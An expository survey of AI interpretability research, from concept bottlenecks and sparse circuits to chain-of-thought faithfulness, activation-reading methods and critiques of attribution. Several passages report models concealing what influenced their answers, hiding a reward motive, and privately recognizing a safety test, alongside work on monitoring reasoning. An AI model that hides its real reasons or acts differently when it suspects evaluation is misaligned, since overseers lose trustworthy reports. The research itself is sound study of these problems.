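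The letter R in the corner of the X-ray can affect the decision even though it is not on the list, through what researchers call information leakage. The first part of the system might estimate the probability of opacity at 0.95 when the letter is present and 0.85 when it is absent. A reader would take both numbers to mean "yes," but the second part can still use the difference, which adds 0.3 to the score. With hundreds of concepts, these small differences can together encode information about the image that the reader does not see. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced the concepts with random words and got similar accuracy, so a concept bottleneck's accuracy may depend little on the concepts it names.

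One remedy is to limit how many concepts can contribute to a decision. This gives the user fewer concepts to check and leaves less room for hidden information, but the example shows that even one concept can carry some.

Choosing the concepts is also difficult. Experts may leave out something the network needs. Many researchers now use language models to list the concepts, but these models sometimes suggest properties that no image can show, such as "spicy" or "loud." De Santis and colleagues, at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, instead took the concepts from a network that had already learned the task. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations and showed a language model, GPT-4.1, ten images that strongly activated each feature and ten that did not. GPT-4.1 proposed a name for each feature and judged whether the named concept appeared in each of about 1,000 images. The team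 used these labels to train a new concept bottleneck.

The researchers tied each concept's value to its name by training on the labels, though the language model could still have labeled some images wrongly. Using the autoencoder's features directly would have been simpler, but a feature's name is only a guess about what the feature responds to.

The resulting systems were consistently more accurate than earlier concept bottlenecks that used the same number of concepts per decision. daily.dev's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, a summary of MIT's announcement, adds that each prediction used at most five concepts and that ordinary black-box networks were still more accurate. At least with this method, then, making image models readable still means losing some accuracy.

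Extracting concepts can also reveal shortcuts. An expert would never list the letter R as a sign of disease, so with an expert's list the letter could affect the decision only by leaking. If the original network relied on the letter, the autoencoder might find it, and a doctor could then see it among the named concepts and remove it. However, the new system only approximates the original network, so a hospital that kept using the original could not assume that the new system's reasons explained the original's decisions.

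### Weight-sparse transformers

A concept bottleneck makes the final decision readable, but the network that recognizes an opacity remains a black box. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make an entire language model easier to read. They trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero, which is equivalent to removing those connections. When each unit has only a few connections, the network has less opportunity to spread one concept over many units, which is part of what makes ordinary networks hard to understand.

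After each training step, the computer kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was left. The computer still calculated updates for the weights set to zero, so a connection could come back if it became useful.

The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they automatically removed as much of the model as possible while keeping performance at or above a fixed standard. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When they removed only the circuit, performance dropped sharply, which is good evidence that the model used it.

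The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head (the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens) uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. The sign of that value determines which mark the model writes. This explanation includes the attention pattern, which the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku do not show.

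Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A simple list needs one, and a list inside another list needs two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. A simple list with one opening bracket among 10 tokens has an average of 0.1. A nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2 if there are 10 tokens, but only 0.05 if there are 40. The model should therefore write only one closing bracket after a long nested list.

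The model made the predicted mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also caused the model to wrongly write two closing brackets for a simple list by putting extra opening brackets in an earlier comment. These results are stronger evidence than the size of the circuits, because the theory correctly predicted the model's mistakes on new inputs.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and performed better, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Even in these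 small models, each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day of a researcher's work to interpret, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple.

Sparse models might still help people understand ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, the team trained a sparse model together with links that translated its activations into those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated this change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can interpret a substantial share of the remaining weights one by one, far more than in ordinary models.

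### The right to an explanation

Bank customers need decisions explained even if the bank has not yet adopted a readable model. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. In 2018, Rudin wrote that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

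A dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month led to a clearer answer. An Austrian phone company refused a customer because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so she had more reason to wonder what had counted against her. One Austrian court found that the credit firm had not told her enough, and another asked the EU's highest court what the firm would have to provide.

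According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the February 2025 ruling requires the firm to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The firm might, for example, tell her how the result would have changed if her data had been different. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. If the firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

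Article 86 of the EU's AI Act sets out a separate right to an explanation, which also covers decisions people make with the help of certain high-risk AI systems. The organization using the system has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might do this by describing how a loan officer used a credit score, without explaining how a network calculated it.

The words "actually applied" suggest that a firm cannot invent a plausible reason, which partly answers Rudin's question. But a true reason does not have to describe the mechanism. Suppose the credit firm tells a customer that two late bills counted against her and that she would have passed without them. That could be true whether the firm uses a simple system that subtracts points for late bills or a neural network that nobody understands. Either way, she could use the firm's answer to challenge a bill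 she had in fact paid on time.

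## Explanations a model gives in its own words

If a language model had made the phone company's credit decision, the customer could have asked it for its reasons, received an answer in ordinary language within seconds, and asked further questions. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read these chains of thought without special training, and a second language model can search millions of them for mistakes or signs of cheating.

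A model can give a plausible reason that played no part in producing its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when, after answering, it said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1. Reasoning written before an answer is more likely to affect it, because the model's earlier text is part of the input it uses to generate the answer. Researchers have also trained models to describe activations in words, so they do not have to rely on what the model under study writes about itself.

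### Slipping a hint into the question

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested chains of thought by adding misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. In one version, the prompt contained sample questions whose correct answer was always (A), and in another, the user suggested an answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. The models' reasoning supported the wrong answers but almost never mentioned the cues. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes this as rationalizing answers that come from superficial features of the prompt.

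In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers applied the same idea to newer models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so a complete record of its reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

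These averages can hide large differences between kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of R1 on 445 logic puzzles found that the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Its reasoning would be quite useful for finding harmful influences, but not for finding everything that affected the answer.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for unfaithful reasoning with ordinary questions, by checking whether a model contradicts itself. For example, a tester might ask whether one river is longer than another, then ask again with the rivers reversed. If the model answers "yes" both times and gives a different argument each time, it has probably fitted at least one argument to an answer it was going to give anyway. Models trained to reason did better than others, but still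 produced some unfaithful reasoning.

The final answer can leave out something that the reasoning mentions, so users may see even less than these experiments suggest. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines these omissions in models whose weights are public. A company that wants to monitor its model should keep the full reasoning, even if it shows customers only the answer.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

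The hints in Anthropic's study were easy to use. A model needs no intermediate steps to get from "a professor favors C" to "C," so it can write about something else. A harder task may leave it less choice about what to write, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before it writes the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

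Suppose the hint says that the number of the correct option is the remainder when 7,853 × 649 is divided by 7. A model that cannot do this calculation internally has to write it out, so anyone reading its reasoning will see that it used the hint. METR, an organization that tests AI models, made this argument in a 2025 post, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness."* When METR repeated the hint experiments with clues that models had to work out before using, the models' reasoning nearly always revealed the clue.

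There is good reason to expect written reasoning to expose a complicated plan if the model needs to write to work the plan out. Researchers can test whether a model needs its written reasoning by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes. Models could often reach the correct answer anyway, so in those cases they did not need the full text. The result varied with the model and the task, and a more capable model may need to write less.

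Researchers increasingly measure "monitorability", or how well a reader can detect what matters from a model's written reasoning. *Lie to Me* cites work showing that monitorability differs sharply between model families, and that reasoning can appear faithful while omitting key factors.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

If a model's written reasoning leaves something out, its activations may still contain it. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations. In a typical training example, the researcher instructs a model to talk like a pirate and saves its activations during a conversation. A second model, usually a copy of the first, receives these activations along with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The researcher knows the correct answer from the instructions and uses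 it as the target for supervised fine-tuning of the second model.

However, the second model could answer correctly without learning anything about how the first one works. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) points out that activations often contain enough information to reconstruct the input text. The second model might recover the words "United States," for example, and use its own knowledge to say that the currency is the dollar. To test this, the researchers gave a model the original text and the question but no activations. On six sets of factual questions, a Llama model averaged 64% this way, the same as a version trained to read activations. A Ministral model did better with the text alone, averaging 68% rather than 61%.

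Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the first model on biographies of fictional people with made-up countries, foods and sports. The second model had never seen these facts, so it could learn them only from the activations. It answered none of the questions correctly. In the reverse experiment, only the second model had learned the fictional facts. It answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, even though the model it was supposed to be describing did not know them. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But the made-up words could only have come from the second model's own training.

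Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their models on a wider range of tasks. Besides the questions about instructions, they used yes-or-no questions about texts and had the models predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations. They called the results activation oracles. To feed in an activation, v, they put a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt and changed the activation at that position, h, to

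h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

The vertical bars mean length. The formula scales v to the length of h before adding it, so that an unusually large activation does not overwhelm the oracle.

In one test, the team used 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from these models, and the word did not appear in the text. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, the team taught models the favorite foods and other details of 100 fictional people, then gave each model only a person's name. The oracles for three models with public weights answered about 14% of questions correctly, up from 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%.

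These results show that oracles can read some information that is not in the text, but most of their answers in these two tests were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues note that an oracle will often answer even when it has little information, because nobody has trained it to express uncertainty. An investigator could use the answers as leads but would have to confirm them by other means. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still describes reconstruction of the text as an obstacle to testing oracles, and proposes improving the training conversations and using activations from several layers.

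### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which researchers don't have for most of what happens inside a model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoided this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both based on the model under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations, but it uses a dictionary of features instead of ordinary English.

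The computer trains both parts to minimize the reconstruction error:

L = average of |h − ĥ|²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The rebuilding part learns by ordinary back-propagation. The describing part chooses words, which cannot change by tiny amounts, so it learns by reinforcement. The computer tries several descriptions and makes those that lead to smaller errors more likely.

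Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The Claude autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the remaining error was between 20% and 40% of what guessing the average would produce.

This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two parts could learn a private code, and in some early experiments the descriptions did turn into garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model, and penalized the describing part for drifting too far from its starting point. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly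 worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The team also tested the descriptions on facts the team knew from the context, such as a user's occupation. The descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, accuracy on one set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably have done well on all these tests, so they are better evidence that training improves the descriptions than that the descriptions reveal anything hidden.

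An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 provides stronger evidence. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the autoencoder's description of its activation did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not specify which number to write, so the description had apparently captured something that influenced the choice. However, the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

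Descriptions can also suggest where to look for the cause of a problem. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model switched, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne, so the switch did not depend on the mention of vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

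A description is harder to check when only the model's activations could confirm it. In a safety test, Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer and declined. In one run its reasoning did not question whether the situation was real, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." To test such descriptions, the researchers changed conditions that should make a model more or less likely to recognize a test. When they rewrote the prompts for 11 tests to be more realistic, signs of recognition in the descriptions decreased or stayed the same in every case, though some differences were small enough to be chance. This supports using the descriptions to compare tests, but not to calculate how often the model recognizes one.

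### Fluent inventions

The descriptions also contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder's description included a specific historical source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. False statements did not become noticeably rarer with training. Readers can check claims about the passage against its text, but they cannot check claims about what the model was planning in this way.

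In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) explains why training may not remove these errors. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild one activation, but doesn't test whether the description rules out a similar but false one. For example, "The user is asking about a Korean king" and "The user is asking about a Korean queen" may lead to almost the same reconstruction.

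Denamganaï tested this by ranking descriptions with the part of the autoencoder that rebuilds activations from them. The right description ranked above one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the right one ranked higher only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and with only 35 cases the standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so the result does not clearly differ from chance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title. The test covered only one autoencoder, but it gave that autoencoder an advantage, because each reconstruction could be compared with the true activation, which a person reading the description cannot do.

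In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used activations from several layers and positions, and reduced the number of false claims. Returning to the hint experiments, they also tested whether the descriptions reveal that a hint misled the model. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but further training made some worse. A better reconstruction score is therefore not a reliable sign that an autoencoder has become more useful to an investigator.

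Computation is another limit. An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so covering every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Investigators have to choose which parts to examine and can miss something in the rest.

### Can a model report its own internal states?

A separate describer would be unnecessary if the model could report its own activations accurately. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can do this by injecting a "thought". He recorded a model's activations for a word, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what it was about. The word did not appear in the conversation, so the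 model could not get the answer from the text. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the thought about 20% of the time. This is evidence that the model has some access to its own activations, but far too little for its reports to be reliable.

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed an explanation for why models can report only some of their internal states. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes its name from a theory that information in the brain becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared "workspace." Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a person who can describe an image that comes to mind, but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

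The researchers looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with the average effect of a small change in one layer's activations on those of the final layer:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Here h stands for the activations of the layer under study. The average covers 1,000 texts and, within each text, the current position and all later ones. Multiplying a particular set of activations by J estimates their usual effect on the final layer. The model's normal output step then converts the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of what the model is ready to output.

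When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was high on the list just before the model wrote "Soccer." Swapping the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made it answer "Rugby." The researchers also repeated Lindsey's experiment by injecting single directions from the lens, such as the one for "lightning." The model named the injected word in most trials. However, the task was easier than Lindsey's because the researchers had written the start of the model's reply, which claimed to have detected a thought, and the model only had to say what the thought was.

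To find out whether these directions are special, the team split the activations for each concept into a part they could express in a few words using the lens and a remainder. The first part made up only 6% to 7% of the variation. But when they swapped it for the same part of another concept, the new concept's word was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The method itself explains some of this difference, because the researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on words.

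The model also reasons with these directions when it does not write its reasoning down. The team asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly," the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the output. When the researchers suppressed the workspace, the model could still write fluently but did worse at more complicated reasoning. The lens might therefore reveal steps that a chain of thought leaves out, although it can miss concepts that take more than one token to write.

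The model also uses information that does not appear in the workspace. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" was not among the lens's top words while the model read the passage. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared as the model read the same passage. The model used the grammatical rule both times but put it into a reportable form only when the question required it. A reason a model gives after answering may likewise be something it first puts into words when asked.

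## Whether an explanation describes what the network did

Heatmaps and circuits can be as misleading as a model's own account of its reasons. An explanation is faithful only if it describes the computation that produced the network's answer. A heatmap that highlights a bird's outline in a photograph will probably convince people, because they also look at the bird to identify it, but the network may have used something else. Supporters of unmasking therefore need a way to tell faithful explanations from merely plausible ones.

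### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps, another name for this kind of heatmap, depend on what a network has learned. Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a researcher replaces them with random numbers, the network can no longer recognize anything, so a heatmap that describes its computation should change a lot. The team randomized the weights of image-recognition networks layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and made new heatmaps at each step.

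Randomizing the network's weights changed the plain gradient maps, as it should. Guided backpropagation works like the plain gradient method, except that it discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random.

In a second check, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks could memorize the shuffled labels but could not learn any real connection between images and labels. When one of these networks received a handwritten zero, the map from guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

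Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained network, and found them strikingly similar. The fact that a heatmap traces the bird is therefore not a good reason to trust it, because an edge detector would trace the bird too.

Integrated gradients is a close relative of the Expected Gradients method that DeGrave's team used on X-rays. After several layers were randomized, the method's map still showed the bird but had lost the pattern of which pixels counted for and against the answer. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so shapes in the photograph appear in the map whatever the network does. DeGrave's team also edited the X-rays, so it did not rely on such maps alone.

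A method that fails the check may still be useful for some tasks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape, so the researchers knew which object each heatmap should highlight. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right one, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The original result may therefore depend partly on the pictures. If a photograph contains only one prominent object, a method has little else to highlight, so a map of that object is weak evidence about the network.

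### An impossibility theorem for attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods cannot reliably answer questions that people use them for. The theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up as follows:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Here the φ's are the scores of the n features, f(x) is the network's output for the input x, and the baseline is a set of reference inputs. A method is linear if each feature's score depends only on that feature's contribution whenever the network adds up a separate contribution from each feature. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

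The theorem also assumes that a feature can vary continuously, that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about, and that the network is flexible enough to behave differently near the input and farther from it. Ordinary neural networks easily meet the last condition.

Suppose two loan models use only a customer's income. Both give a customer who earns $40,000 a 60% chance of repaying, and both give the baseline customer, who earns nothing, a 20% chance. Completeness requires income's score to be 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 in both models. But if the customer earned $5,000 more, Model A would raise her chance to 65% and Model B would lower it to 55%. Nobody can tell from the identical scores whether a higher income would help her.

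The general proof uses the same idea. For any behavior near $40,000 and any score, we can construct a model that has both by keeping its outputs near $40,000 unchanged and adjusting its outputs for distant incomes until they produce that score. If there are other features, the model can ignore them.

The theorem states the result as a limit on any rule for interpreting the scores:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

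In the loan example, sensitivity is how often the rule is guaranteed to be right for models in which a higher income would hurt the customer, and specificity is the same guarantee for models in which it would help. If sensitivity is about 70%, specificity can be no more than about 30%, which is no better than ignoring the scores and tossing a weighted coin.

This guarantee covers every model that meets the assumptions, including some that training might never produce. The team therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.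 The image results are less worrying than they seem, because the researchers treated every pixel as a separate feature, while people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap, such as a copyright tag.

A user with a precise question can avoid the problem by putting the question to the model directly. For example, a tester might ask whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the tester knows a limit on how steeply the output can rise or fall, then n random tries will detect such an effect with a probability of

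1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest effect of interest, δ is the largest change to the feature, and L is the limit on steepness. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five tries give a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. A model that ignores the feature will never cause a false alarm.

The number of tries grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that for a watermark of ten pixels, a tester would need roughly 20,000 tries to detect over 90% of such effects. A computer can run that many, but not the number needed for a watermark of several hundred pixels. The tester would then have to ask a narrower question, such as whether swapping one letter for another changes the diagnosis.

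### When methods disagree

Many people try several explanation methods and hope that the results match. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a refused loan where one method showed that a past bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal and another showed that it had counted against it.

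The team then compared six methods. For a network trained to predict COMPAS risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, the team compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. Most pairs put fewer than one in ten of these words in the same position.

LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed on about 95% of the regions they ranked as most important in image classifications. This is only modest support for either method, since the two work in much the same way and could easily make the same mistake.

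Two methods can disagree and both be correct. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value compares a prediction with an average one. But users often want one answer and have no good way to choose. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or did not know how to decide.

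*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods disagree less about them. This could be useful if it makes networks easier to explain, but the methods could also end up agreeing on a false explanation. People who want to hide what a model relies on can also make attribution methods give misleading results.

Rankings can also change when a developer retrains a network. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete (covering every feature) when the features are strongly correlated. Suppose that customers' incomes and spending nearly always rise together. One training run might produce a network that relies mainly on income, and the next might produce an equally accurate one that relies mainly on spending. A ranking that stays the same for both networks must be wrong about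 one of them, unless it leaves the two features unranked. This doesn't rule out a faithful explanation of one particular network, but it is a bigger problem for a scientist who hopes that the ranking will reveal something about the world, such as an unknown risk factor for cancer.

### Convincing features in untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses at the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper warns that attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal experiments can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

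In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) investigated this problem in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers often have a language model describe them, as De Santis's team did. To score each description, Heap's team gave a language model passages with certain tokens marked and asked it to judge from the description whether the feature was active at those tokens.

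In the larger models, the descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. A likely reason is that even a random network usually produces similar activations each time it processes the same word. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for a word such as "serendipitous", and a language model can describe that feature correctly, even though the network itself did not learn it. In a control experiment that supports this account, Heap and colleagues gave each token new random input numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

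The team did find a difference between trained and random networks when it measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the formula

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activity. A feature that responds to only one token has an H of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an H of 3. In the trained models, H rose in the later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In the random ones it stayed low. Heap and colleagues therefore do not conclude that SAEs fail to find anything a network has learned. Their results show that a high score for descriptions is not enough to establish that an SAE has succeeded.

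The evidence for the Texas and California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku is stronger than descriptions alone, because swapping the features changed the model's answer from one state's capital to the other's. A network with random weights would not reliably output either capital.

### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Experiments that change a network's internals are much harder for an explanation to pass by luck, but more than one explanation can pass them. For example, a loan network might refuse anyone with a late bill, a past default or both. One of its units is 1 for these applicants and 0 for everyone else, and the network refuses whenever the unit is 1. A researcher tests the unit on one applicant with no problems, one with only a late bill and one with only a default. The network refuses the first applicant when the researcher copies in the unit's value from either of the other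 two, and it accepts the other two when the researcher copies in the value from the first.

The researcher concludes that the unit means "exactly one problem." This explanation correctly predicts the result of every swap, but it is wrong because the unit means "at least one problem." The two explanations predict different results only for an applicant with both a late bill and a default, and the researcher did not test such an applicant.

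Adding that applicant would settle this case, but even testing every possible input may leave several explanations that fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, and its task was to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The researchers tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that still gave all the right answers. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps, such as "and" and "or," that fitted its activations.

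They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for the task and looking for places in the network that might carry them out. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to the network's activations so that every intervention had the predicted effect. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so these experiments could not show which one the network used.

Redundancy is one reason for such results. Suppose the loan network has two copies of its problem unit and refuses an applicant if either copy is 1. A circuit containing either copy alone reproduces all the network's answers.

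When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once, perhaps because less of the network was then redundant. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

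These totals exaggerate the number of different algorithms, because the team counted the same algorithm as two explanations when it appeared in two places. Even the digit network was tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may not have the same problem, but they argue that anyone who thinks so should show why it would disappear. That is reasonable, since nobody can list every circuit in a large model to check.

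When several explanations of a network pass, the choice between them may not matter, provided they agree about every input and every change that anyone might make. A user can then pick whichever is more convenient, as physicists do with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. But "exactly one problem" and "at least one problem" give different results for an applicant with both a late bill and a default, so that applicant has good reason to care which one describes the unit.

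### Tests that a false explanation would fail

Researchers can rule out many false explanations by asking more of each one. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring both whether a part of the network is necessary for a behavior and whether it is sufficient:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the part ÷ normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the part ÷ normal performance

In the loan network with two copies of the problem unit, performance could be measured as the share of applicants with problems whom the network refuses. Either copy alone has a sufficiency of 1, because the network needs only one copy to refuse all of these applicants. But its necessity is 0, because the network still refuses them all when that copy is removed. The two copies together score 1 on both measures, so a researcher who requires both sufficiency and necessity can reject the circuits that contain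 only one copy.

The whole network would also score 1 on both measures, so the researcher must also look for a small set of parts. In Méloux's experiments, preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. The scores also don't determine what a part means, because the pair of units would score the same whether the researcher labeled it "exactly one problem" or "at least one problem."

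A score is easier to interpret next to one from a random baseline. Removing any 50 units might damage a network's performance, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a proposed circuit with random sets with the same number of parts. For SAEs, the results from Heap's team suggest repeating the analysis on a network with random weights. A description score of 0.8 would not be impressive if random networks also scored 0.8.

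Another approach is to use the explanation to predict what the network will do with new inputs. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much more often people predict a model's behavior correctly with the explanation than without it. The choice of inputs matters, since an explanation can score well on cases that people would have predicted anyway. The most useful inputs are those for which rival explanations lead to different predictions, such as the applicant with two problems. The long nested lists in OpenAI's bracket experiment were such inputs, since someone who thought the model counted brackets properly would not have expected it to fail on them.

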